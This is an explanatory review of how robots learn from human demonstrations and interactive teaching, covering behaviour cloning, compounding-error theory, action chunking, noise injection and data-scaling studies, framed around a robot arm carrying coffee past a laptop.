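# Recorded Demonstrations and Interactive Teaching for Robots: Unseen Situations, Personal Preferences and Safety

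## How robots learn from people, and what is in dispute

In robot learning from people, a person shows, tells or corrects a machine instead of writing out its movements in code. Engineers have worked on this for decades, at first calling it programming by demonstration. In the past few years, companies and laboratories have scaled it up, recording thousands of hours of people steering robot arms and training large neural networks on the recordings. They hope the robots will manage in homes they have never entered. Other researchers think a robot working among people will have to keep learning from them after it arrives.

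One household task illustrates most of the disagreement between the two sides. A robot arm has to carry a full mug of coffee across a table, sometimes with a laptop in the way. Researchers have used versions of this task for years. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches the arm to keep its distance from a laptop by starting with the arm above it and moving the arm away until the gap feels comfortable. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the laptop is moved after training, and what the robot learned about the old position doesn't cover the new one.

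### From recordings to a policy

The arm needs a rule, called a policy, that turns what it senses into its next action. For the mug task, the policy takes a camera image and the current joint angles and outputs a small gripper movement, several times a second. A programmer could try to write the policy by hand, but would have to foresee every mug, every table and every place a laptop might be.

The usual alternative is to learn the rule from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, stored as a series of situations paired with actions. Often the person steers the robot from a distance with a joystick, a control panel or a virtual-reality controller, but they may instead take hold of the robot's arm and move it through the task. Some groups record people without a robot. At MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), volunteers chop vegetables and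 pour liquids while wearing sensors that log joint and muscle movements, gaze and fingertip pressure, according to the lab's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Such recordings contain no robot commands, so somebody still has to work out which robot movement corresponds to which human one.

Remote steering avoids that problem because the commands are recorded in the file. *TeleDex* (2026), for example, presents a system for steering robot hands and arms. The researchers steered a simulated robot through 120 episodes of putting a banana and an orange on a plate, and saved camera images and the robot's state along with the commands. A plain neural network trained on those files then completed the task in 16 of 20 trials.

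The training method in that example was behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Write the recordings as pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, where $s_i$ is a situation and $a_i$ is what the person did in it, and write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. One common version of the method searches for the $\theta$ that minimises

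$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions the person chose. Probabilities are useful because people solve the same problem in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass the laptop on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimised the squared distance to all the demonstrations would average the two routes and pass over the keyboard. A policy that learns a distribution over actions can represent both routes and pick one.

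Behaviour cloning is popular for practical reasons. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, notes that nobody has to design a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour by how well it meets the objective) and that the robot takes fewer risks than it would by learning through trial and error. The lower risk matters when, for example, the robot is holding hot coffee.

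Still, the formula has no term for laptops, spills or bystanders. The laptop affects the policy only to the extent that demonstrators moved differently when it was there. If it is at the left edge of the table in every recording, the recordings don't show what the arm should do when the laptop is in the middle. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets is called distribution shift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls it covariate shift and ranks it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. Fresh camera images during the task help, since the arm can react if someone bumps the table, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) cautions that sensing a deviation does not ensure that the demonstrations covered it.

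The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models. Their makers begin with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and then train it further on robot demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design as a policy of the form

$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1} \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t),$$

where $I_t$ is one or more camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is a verbal command such as "take the mug to the far end", and $q_t$ is the robot's own state, for instance its joint angles. The output is a chunk of $H$ future actions, which the robot carries out in whole or in part before it looks again. In OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, one action consists of seven values: three for moving the gripper through space, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it, as *Are Foundation Models the Route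 to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) explains. Most of these models see only the present moment. If the coffee slopped towards the rim two seconds ago and has since settled, they have no record of it.

### The claim that pre-training will not suffice

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in December 2025, Kim Baraka and 18 co-authors argue against relying on this approach alone. They hold that programming or training a robot in advance "will not be enough for fail proof deployment" in unstructured places full of people, because robots are likely to meet situations that nobody prepared them for and will always need further adjustment to fit the preferences, values or needs of the particular people they serve.

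The mug example shows how the two reasons differ. A laptop in a place where no demonstrator saw one is an unseen situation. Conflicting preferences are a separate difficulty, which remains even if the recordings include every possible laptop position. One owner wants the mug kept far from the laptop, while another wants the coffee hot and does not mind if the arm passes close to the laptop. The recordings may contain both styles, but the robot still has to find out which owner it is serving.

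This is a position paper that grew out of three workshops. It reports no experiment, and its authors say they did not set out to survey the literature. They start from the statement about pre-training rather than derive it, and the five applications they describe, from physical therapy to assisted driving, are mostly hypothetical. They also write as advocates, and one of their stated aims is to warn that interactive teaching may lose out to the search for a general-purpose robot built on massive datasets.

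Taken literally, the "fail proof" claim is almost too easy to accept, because no machine in a busy kitchen is likely to be fail proof, with or without a teacher. It is more useful to ask how much live teaching adds to a robot with good pre-training, and for which failures. The two reasons given for the claim also differ in strength. The authors call unseen situations "likely", which leaves room for data to make them rare. They make a much stronger claim about personal adjustment, which they say will always be needed.

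### What counts as teaching

Baraka and colleagues set four minimal conditions for what they call human-interactive robot learning:

1. At least one robot interacts with at least one human.
2. The robot learns through the interaction, so that its performance on a task improves over time.
3. The human acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
4. The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the human's input.

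The last condition rules out most behaviour cloning. If someone records fifty demonstrations of carrying a mug and an engineer later trains a policy on them, nothing the robot did shaped what the person showed it. If the owner instead sees the arm drift towards the laptop and pushes it aside, the condition holds, because the robot's motion prompted the push. But if the arm takes the same bad path the next morning, the push was only an intervention, because the robot learned nothing from it.

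The push may plausibly teach the robot more than another recording made in advance would. In their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) argue that feedback given while the robot acts covers the situations that the robot's own behaviour leads to, which reduces the mismatch between the teacher's experience and the learner's.

A teaching signal is anything a person does to change what the robot learns. Baraka and colleagues sort the common ones into four types, each with its own drawbacks.

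| Teaching signal | With the mug | A strength | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The owner steers the arm around the laptop from start to finish | Supplies a concrete example, even of a complex task | Covers only a limited set of situations |
| Correction | The owner sees the arm drift towards the laptop and pushes it aside | Targets the specific thing that needs to change | Depends on the teacher identifying the error accurately |
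| Evaluation, or rating | The owner presses "bad" after the mug passes over the keyboard | Takes little effort to give | Offers no specific guidance on what to do instead |
| Ranking | The owner watches two trips and picks the better one | Captures subtle preferences without exact numbers | Gives no absolute measure, so the better of two bad trips still wins |

A person watching the robot can correct it by taking over the steering for a while, giving it a brief push, or telling it what to change. Baraka and colleagues treat natural language separately because one sentence can give several signals. For example, "too close, go round the back next time" both rates the last trip and corrects it. But the robot has to connect the words to what it perceives, and work out which edge of the table is "the back".

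The owner can start the exchange by stepping in when something looks wrong, or the robot can start it by asking for help when it detects a gap in its knowledge. The robot's requests can direct the owner's effort to where it is most useful, but they also interrupt people who have other things to do.

### Three questions inside the word "safe"

Baraka and colleagues promise that interaction will help robots explore more safely, prevent catastrophic failures and fit human preferences. People often blur these benefits together when they call a home robot "safe", but completing a task, doing it as a particular person wants and avoiding harm are different things.

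A robot can complete its task, follow its owner's preferences or act safely without doing all three. An arm that carries a mug of coffee directly over a laptop's keyboard without spilling has completed the task and harmed nothing on this occasion, but the laptop's owner could reasonably object. An arm that freezes whenever it detects a laptop does no damage, but it doesn't deliver the coffee. A third arm, which has learned from its owner's pushes to swing very wide of the laptop, completes the task as it was taught, but it is the most dangerous of the three because it now carries hot coffee past the face of a child at the end of the table.

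In that case the teaching itself created the danger. Baraka and colleagues name dangerous teaching signals, whether from honest mistakes or bad intent, as one of the two main sources of unsafe behaviour in interactive learning. The other is algorithms without safety boundaries. They propose a check that blocks dangerous actions whatever the user teaches, so even on their account a willing teacher is not enough to prevent harm.

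Avoiding harm also concerns risk, not only what went wrong in a given trial. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. They distinguish it from robustness, which is maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. The result of 16 successes in 20 trials with the fruit measures task completion, but it does not show whether the four failures were harmless fumbles or movements that would have broken something on a real table.

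Teaching a robot a single task can involve both safety and personal preference. In a user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a real robot arm to keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Each of these is a feature, a measurable property of behaviour that a reward function can weigh. Distance from people directly affects the risk of harm, while height above the table may be more a matter of preference. A single average score over the four features would hide which of them the robot had got wrong.

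### The case for more data

Many roboticists doubt that ordinary owners will need to teach their robots at all. They argue that if the training data include enough kitchens, mugs and laptops, a new kitchen won't differ from those in the data in any way that matters, so the robot will work from the start and most users will never have to correct it. That would also spare users the work of teaching, which even Baraka and colleagues admit can be a bother.

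In May 2025, six roboticists at a conference in Atlanta debated whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the debate. Daniela Rus of MIT argued that clean physical models fail outside controlled settings and that robots need experience, which comes from data. Her MIT colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. He said that as the set of demonstrations grew across tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers had once programmed by hand. If that pattern holds widely, it weakens the first of Baraka and colleagues' reasons, because a robot that recovers well can handle many situations that nobody recorded.

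According to MIT CSAIL, Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park opposed Rus and Tedrake by arguing for mathematical models and physical principles, partly for safety reasons. They did not defend live teaching, so someone can agree with them and still see no need for owners to train their robots.

Companies argue more strongly for the value of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (2026) announces a new model and says that, with more training, its predecessor improved on every tracked task it had not been trained on. The company also claims that performance on some tasks is now starting to pass the level needed for commercial use. The Robot Report puts the new model's dataset at half a million hours of real-world data. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and improvement on tasks the company chose to track is weaker evidence than performance in strangers' homes.

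Baraka and colleagues argue that the first home robots will have to learn from far less data than language models, which learn from trillions of text fragments. A robot recording 30 samples a second would need more than a thousand years to gather one trillion. That calculation is correct for a single robot, but a thousand robots running day and night would collect a thousand years of data in one year. One company already claims to hold half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. It is also unclear whether a robot needs as many samples as a language model, or whether a camera frame and a text fragment are comparable units. Baraka and colleagues raise other objections that are harder to dismiss: what people teach in daily life is noisy and contradictory, and a robot cannot always count on a connection to a data centre.

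Newer results also make the opposing positions less distinct. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that a large pretrained model performed short manipulation tasks with an average success rate of 59% when given 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration, and 83% after brief extra training on five minutes of data per task. The company calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest. If these rates improve, pre-training may make teaching so easy that owners do more of it.

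Personal preferences are harder for the data camp to handle, but a vision-language-action model takes verbal commands, so an owner could say "keep the mug low and well clear of the laptop" each time, without the robot learning anything. Under Baraka and colleagues' definition, this would not count as interactive learning unless the robot did better the next day without a reminder. Many owners may not care about the definition, but they will care how often they have to repeat themselves and whether the arm keeps the mug as far from the laptop as they want.

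## Why small mistakes grow when a robot copies recorded behaviour

A cloned policy can accurately predict a person's actions in recordings it was not trained on and still fail once it controls the robot. The person's actions led to every situation in the recordings, but the robot's own actions can lead it into situations the person never reached, even if nothing else in the room changes.

Suppose every demonstrator carried the mug along nearly the same curve, about 20 cm from the laptop. The trained policy turns slightly too late, and in the next camera image the mug is 19 cm away. Few recordings contain that view, so the next action is a little less accurate and takes the mug to 17 cm. No recording shows the mug that close, so training has not determined what the policy does there. It may steer back, carry straight on or turn towards the laptop.

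In symbols, let $f$ stand for the physics that turns a situation and an action into the next situation:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

The action $a_t$ comes from the person during recording but from the policy during operation. An error in the policy's action therefore changes $s_{t+1}$, the policy's next input. Small mistakes grow as each one leads to less familiar situations, which is called compounding error.

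Distribution shift can therefore come from the robot's own actions as well as from outside changes, such as a moved laptop. An engineer can plan for moved laptops by recording more demonstrations with the laptop in different places. The robot's drift away from the recorded situations is harder to plan for, because it depends on mistakes that nobody can observe until the policy has been trained.

### A penalty that grows with the square of the task length

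In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how large the damage can get, in a result that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the person's, measured in situations that the person's own behaviour leads to. Let the task have $T$ steps, each costing at most 1. Then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the person's by at most an amount of order

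$$\varepsilon T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of making a mistake, and the other from the steps that follow it. Until its first mistake, the robot is in exactly the situations the person would have been in, so $\varepsilon$ applies, and the chance of a mistake somewhere along the way is at most $\varepsilon T$. After that mistake, $\varepsilon$ does not predict how the robot will do, because it describes only the person's situations. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most $T$ of them.

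Take a mug trip of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, with a cost of 1 for each step the mug spends off course. If the robot never recovers from a slip, the chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$, and the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

About 90% of the trips have no slip. In the rest, the mug is off course for 51 steps on average, so the average over all trips is about 5 steps. The bound is 10, roughly twice that, because it counts every slip as 100 steps off course, although the average slip happens about halfway through the trip.

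Now suppose the robot returns to its course at the next step. Each slip then puts it off course for one step, so the expected number of steps off course is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$, about 49 times fewer than for the robot that never recovers. Both robots would score the same on a test against the recordings. If recovery takes ten steps, the expected number is a little under 1. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises the expected number from 4.9 to 18.8 for the robot that never recovers, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 for the one that recovers at once.

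Recovering from mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them, but flawless demonstrations contain no examples of recovery. This is the classical argument for having an expert label the situations that the robot itself gets into, as the DAgger algorithm does. When mistakes are easy to undo, DAgger's bound on total error grows only in proportion to the number of time steps, $T$.

Still, $\varepsilon T^2$ is an upper bound. Ross and Bagnell showed that some tasks reach it, including one with just three possible situations, but an ordinary task may stay far below it.

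### When a long task carries no extra penalty

Foster and colleagues doubted that learning from recordings really leads to the squared penalty. The older analysis scored a policy by the number of steps on which it disagreed with the expert. Practitioners more often train with the logarithmic loss $L(\theta)$ from the previous section. Minimising it means choosing the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable.

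That allowed them to bound instead the probability that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run. In the mug example, this is the roughly 10% of trips that contain a slip. The expert's run and the copy's run are identical until the copy departs, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The bound therefore doesn't have to account for the mismatch between training and operation, which removes one factor of $T$.

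For a set of candidate policies $\Pi$ and $n$ demonstrations, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra cost is no more than

$$\frac{8R \,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. $T$ does not appear. If a spilled trip costs 1 in total and there are 1,000 candidate policies, then 1,000 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, an expected extra cost below 0.09. The guarantee is the same for a trip of 100 steps and one of 10,000. Real networks have far more than 1,000 possible settings, and Foster and colleagues extend the argument to infinite sets.

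The penalty for length vanishes only under these conditions:

- One of the candidate policies reproduces the expert exactly.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. (The penalty can also vanish for an expert who varies, but with a weaker guarantee.)
- The total cost of a run has a fixed cap, however long the run is.
- The set of candidates does not get more complex as the task gets longer. This usually holds when one network chooses the action at every step, as in almost all practical work.

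Relaxing these conditions brings back some or all of the penalty. The table shows how fast the number of demonstrations must grow to keep the extra cost below a fixed level, according to Foster and colleagues.

| Expert and policy | Whole run has a fixed maximum cost | Every step can cost up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, one network for all steps | No growth with $T$ | In proportion to $T$ |
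| Consistent expert, a separate rule for each step | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |
| Varying expert, one network for all steps | No growth with $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

The bottom row is probably the closest to a home robot, because people vary. With a varying expert, halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The squared growth in that row becomes proportional if no single action can change the outcome much.

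Foster and colleagues also ask whether learning from a live expert would work better than learning from recordings. They construct a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which any mistake is easy to undo. Even a learner that can ask the expert at every step performs worse than the expert, on average, by an amount proportional to $T/n$. Cloning with the logarithmic loss already achieves that rate from recordings, so no live method can improve on it for every set of policies.

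Despite this finding, live expert advice still outperforms recordings alone when the policy uses a separate rule for each step. It can also do so when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to repair. In one construction by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first move is so intricate that a learner with only recordings needs a huge number of them. A learner that can get the first move wrong and then ask what to do next needs only a handful of episodes, because the repair is simple. Two other constructions favour a live expert who scores the alternative actions, and a learner that deliberately visits informative situations. Foster and colleagues call some of these examples contrived, but they expect live interaction to help in practice on some problems.

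In a kitchen, the condition most likely to fail is that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly. A person carrying coffee may slow down because she hears a child running in the hall. A robot without a microphone cannot learn to reproduce her behaviour, however many recordings it gets. Some disagreement with the expert then remains at every step and, in the standard analysis, is again multiplied by the length of the task. Foster and colleagues leave open how much a live expert would help in this case.

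Their experiments met the matching condition by design. They trained a neural network to act as the expert, recorded it, and then trained a second network of the same architecture from scratch on the recordings. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between copy and expert did not grow appreciably as they lengthened the runs. The gap did grow in a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complicated expert. The experiments used no human experts or physical robots.

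### Why continuous movements bring the problem back

Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as a gripper movement of 3.14 mm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that both earlier guarantees depend on the copy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is a reasonable aim when the actions are chess moves or words, but when they are real numbers, the copy can be very close to the expert in every situation without ever matching it exactly. Rounding movements to a grid restores exact matches but introduces a rounding error, which can also compound.

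Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure how far the copy's action is from the expert's, and ask how much that distance grows once the robot runs. Their first result concerns *stable* systems, which ought to be easy because the effect of a nudge fades by a constant factor at each step. Many robot arms behave this way because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards its commanded position. The result requires stability both when the robot receives no commands and when the expert is in control.

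They also restrict the learner to what they call simple policies, which react smoothly to the current situation and contain either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. Let $\eta$ be the error the learner can reach on the expert's own situations. For some tasks in their family, any method that returns a simple policy ends up with an extra cost of at least a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^{T}\,\eta,\; c\},$$

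where the cap $c$ depends on how sharply the policy may react. Over 100 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 131. Over 200 steps it is more than 17,000.

The proof uses two systems that produce the same recordings. In both, the expert moves only along one line, which we can call forwards, and gives the same commands, which produce the same motions. The systems differ in how they respond to a sideways error, but no demonstration contains one.

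Simchowitz and colleagues write the systems as small matrices, and one choice of their numbers shows the trap. Once the robot copies the forward commands, a sideways error $e$ evolves as

$$\text{system A: } e_{t+1} = (1.5 + k)\,e_t, \qquad \text{system B: } e_{t+1} = (k - 0.875)\,e_t,$$

where $k$ is the strength of the robot's sideways correction. The expert uses $k = -1.5$ in system A and $k = 0.875$ in system B, and either choice removes the error in one step. But each expert's correction is disastrous in the other system, where it multiplies the error by 2.375 at every step. The best compromise is $k \approx -0.31$, which multiplies the error by about 1.19 in both. After 20 steps the error is 31 times its original size.

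Both systems would settle down if the robot sent no commands. System A would do so because its forward and sideways motions counteract each other. The demonstrated forward commands cancel this effect, so a robot that copies them also needs the sideways correction it never saw. The full proof adds a curved piece of behaviour that no finite set of recordings can determine exactly, which guarantees a small sideways error.

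The result is much worse if the system may be unstable without the expert's control, like a robot balancing on two legs. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\min\{2^{T}\eta,\,1\}$, under which an initial error of one thousandth reaches the cap in about ten steps. The bound covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including methods that remember the past, act at random or know the cost function. The theorem requires the state to have enough dimensions, but the required number rises slowly with the length of the task and is 43 for 100 steps.

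These worst-case results prove that mistakes grow badly in some tasks, but nobody has shown that carrying a mug is one of them. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The results do show that a better training algorithm cannot guarantee that flawless recordings will be sufficient for every task.

The two-system example also suggests a remedy, because a single recording of the expert correcting a sideways error would reveal which system the robot is in. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that plain behaviour cloning works, even when the system is unstable without control, if the expert's situations are spread smoothly around the usual path instead of lying on a thin line and the expert reliably brings the system back. The policies must also be smooth, and the training error must already be low. Under these conditions, the error on the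 robot is at most the training error multiplied by a factor that grows in proportion to $T$, plus a small term for situations near the edge of the data.

Human demonstrators don't move perfectly steadily, so their recordings may include some of this spread without anyone planning it. This is one possible explanation for the error recovery that Russ Tedrake described at the Atlanta debate. If so, deleting every clumsy demonstration could make the policy worse.

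### Executing several actions before looking again

A developer who cannot change the recordings can still change the policy, for example by having the robot carry out more of each predicted chunk of actions before it takes in a new camera image. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can stop errors from compounding in stable systems, even though engineers normally want more frequent feedback.

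In such a system, errors fade by themselves, but the policy's faulty reactions amplify them. Suppose an error shrinks by 10% at each step but triples every time the policy looks and reacts. If the policy reacts at every step, the error grows exponentially. If it carries out a chunk of $H$ actions before looking again, the error changes by a factor of $3 \times 0.9^{H}$ per chunk, which falls below 1 once $H$ reaches 11. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, so fairly short chunks are enough. Zhang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the error on the robot stays within a constant multiple of the training error for tasks of any length.

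The benefit comes from *executing* the chunk. A policy that predicts sixteen actions, carries out one and then predicts again still reacts at every step. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations from an expert network and tested them on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. With the same trained policy, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the policy had learned to predict mattered less.

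Chunking fails when the system is not stable by itself. Zhang and colleagues found it disastrous on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a low-level controller to steady it. They therefore recommend chunking for arms whose policy outputs target positions that a fast controller tracks. Even on these arms, the policy does not react to new camera images during a chunk, so the arm is slower to respond when a child reaches for the mug. The theorem concerns how closely the robot follows the expert and does not account for people who move into the robot's way.

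Diffusion policies, another popular remedy, start from random numbers and remove the noise in several rounds until an action, or a chunk of actions, remains. Developers usually choose them because they can represent several routes to the same goal. Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that they also help when the expert has only one route, because the policy's randomness can vary with the situation.

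The two-system example shows why breaking the rules for simple policies can help. A policy that alternates between the two experts' corrections, $k=-1.5$ and then $k=0.875$, removes the sideways error within two steps in either system. At worst, it first multiplies the error by 2.375. Switching randomly between the two corrections also works most of the time. A diffusion policy is not instructed to switch corrections, but it is free to behave in ways that a policy with a smooth, fixed reaction cannot.

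Simchowitz and colleagues compared these designs in simulation on the task from their proof. Ordinary behaviour cloning did badly, and its performance on the running system worsened during training even as its error on held-back recordings fell. A diffusion policy that executed one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But random commands eventually beat all the learned policies, because the system is stable if left alone and random commands do not react to errors. The task was built to be hard, so the ranking supports the theory but does not show how much these designs would help a real robot arm.

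They also prove that even for a broad class of smooth random policies, the error on the robot either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly than the training error as data accumulate. If the system is unstable in enough dimensions, neither chunks nor diffusion can fix a policy trained only on the expert's ordinary recordings.

### Disturbing the robot while the person demonstrates

The remaining option is to change what the recordings contain. In noise injection, software adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands during the demonstration. For example, if the expert commands a movement to the left, the robot might move left and slightly up, but the file stores the expert's original command. The robot is now a little off course, so the expert's next command includes a correction. Over a whole demonstration, this produces many small errors, each paired with its correction.

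Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential growth even in systems that are unstable without control, provided the physics and the expert's behaviour are smooth and the expert can recover from modest disturbances. The error on the robot is then at most the training error times a factor proportional to $T$. The random disturbances don't have to explore every direction equally, because they push the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most corrections.

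The file must store the command the expert intended, not the disturbed one. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues used noise that altered each of six commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the intended commands improved performance, while training on the disturbed commands severely reduced it. Some demonstrations should also remain undisturbed. If every run contains noise, the robot sees too little of the normal path, and the noise leaves an error that better fitting does not remove. The main theorem assumes an even mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs, but in the experiments the exact share made little difference once there were enough disturbed runs.

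In the HalfCheetah tests, plain noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, both sometimes did worse than plain noise injection. DAgger did worse because a poor early policy led the humanoid into situations that were of little use for learning. Plain noise injection needed one round of data collection, and the expert never had to watch the learned policy.

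This weakens Celemin and colleagues' argument for feedback during operation. When the robot's own actions take it only slightly off a demonstrated path, Zhang and colleagues' method can cover many of these deviations in advance. They leave open how much additional rounds of interaction would help.

Their experts, however, were neural networks that responded instantly and consistently to every disturbance. A person steering an arm with a joystick reacts late and may overcorrect, which would be unsafe when the arm is carrying hot coffee. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots.

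The size of the disturbances also matters. Disturbances that are too small don't cover the errors the robot will make, and ones that are too large add recoveries it will never need. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates the right size by giving a trained diffusion policy the situations in a recording and measuring how far its predicted action chunks differ from what the expert did next.

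That comparison is misleading if the policy takes a different but valid route, since the distance between going left and going right around an obstacle is large even when both are fine. Wang and Kantor therefore add some noise to the expert's action and let the policy remove it, which yields an action between the expert's and the policy's own. They run these blended actions in a simulator to estimate how far the policy would drift. They then generate situations at about that distance from the recorded path, each paired with a movement that leads back to it. The expert demonstrates without any disturbance, and the computer adds the errors afterwards.

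Wang and Kantor tested the method on reaching a lever in a cramped engine compartment, using a photorealistic simulator and a simpler two-dimensional version. They report that it beat training without added noise and matched the best noise level they found by trying several. They ran no trials on a physical robot, and a planning program with access to the simulator's internal information served as the expert. The method still depends on a teacher, because the recordings it expands come from moments when the expert took over from the robot. However, the teacher does not have to work against a shaking arm, and each takeover yields more training data.

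All of these disturbances stay close to the demonstrated trips. They can prepare the arm for a mug that is 2 cm off course, but they do not place a laptop in positions missing from the demonstrations.

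## What large demonstration datasets cover and what they miss

The most direct way to prepare a robot for a laptop in a new position is to record people working around laptops in many positions and rooms. Tests in unfamiliar places are the best evidence so far on whether such data can make unseen situations rare.

### From pooled laboratory recordings to strangers' homes

Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, combines existing recordings that laboratories had made of their own robots doing their own tasks. A collaboration of 21 institutions converted the files to a common format. The collection holds more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. DROID, which followed in 2024, consists of recordings planned for the dataset from the start. Over a year, fifty people used the same model of robot arm to record about 76,000 demonstrations in 564 scenes in North America, Asia and Europe.

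In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes deliberately varied the training data, one task at a time, to test how much variety a policy needs, which pooling data does not show. In one task, the robot picks up a drinking bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. People recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using hand-held grippers instead of a robot. The researchers trained policies on different subsets and tested each one five times in each of eight new environments. A tester gave every step of the task up to three points. To limit the tester's bias, the researchers picked the policy for each run at random and kept the starting positions identical.

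Scores rose with the number of environments, roughly following a power law, so each doubling brought a similar proportional gain. Halving the number of demonstrations per environment made hardly any difference. New objects were easier to handle than new places. With 8 training objects, the score on unseen objects passed 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 it passed 0.9. Four people then used the same recipe to collect data for towel folding and unplugging a charger in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

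Each of those policies could do only one task. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a more general model on longer jobs. The vision-language-action model, also called π0.5, learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile two-armed robots in roughly 100 homes, as well as recordings from other robots in homes and laboratories and captioned pictures from the web. The company tested it in three homes that were not in the training data, with commands such as "place the dishes in the sink". Jobs lasted two to five minutes, and the company averaged the results over ten trials for each task and home. It reports consistent success with dishes, laundry and putting items in a drawer.

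A follow-up experiment in mock homes is more informative, because the company changed only the number of training locations, from 3 to 104, and kept the number of training samples constant. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model that had also trained in the test rooms, so recordings from the owner's kitchen would have added little. That result depended on the other data sources. A model trained only on mobile-robot recordings from the test rooms did significantly worse than the full model, which had no training data from those rooms.

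The score in these tests was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. Readers can't tell from a high average how often the robot finished the job. Physical Intelligence also scored its own product, in three homes. The company lists persistent problems, including unfamiliar drawer handles, spills hidden behind the robot's arm, and opening and closing the same drawer several times while putting things away.

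### What a hundred times more data achieved

Two larger studies from 2026 tested world-action models on many tasks without any extra training for the test. These models predict how the scene will look next and use that prediction to help work out the robot's movements.

The robot maker AgiBot tested physical robots on 100 tasks, using scenes, lighting and objects absent from the training data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that increasing the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the success rate on its main robot from 17.1% to 44.1%. On a second robot, which supplied less than 2% of the data, success rose from 13.4% to 31.1%, so recordings from one machine helped another. Almost every group of skills improved. Skills with better coverage in the data also tended to do better in unfamiliar scenes, with a correlation of 0.80.

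A hundredfold increase in data raised the success rate by 27 points, or 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about 2,500 times as much data, or 75 million hours. The trend may not continue in a straight line, and better models or better-chosen recordings could make it much steeper. Still, the calculation shows why few people in the field now argue for collecting more hours of whatever is easiest to record.

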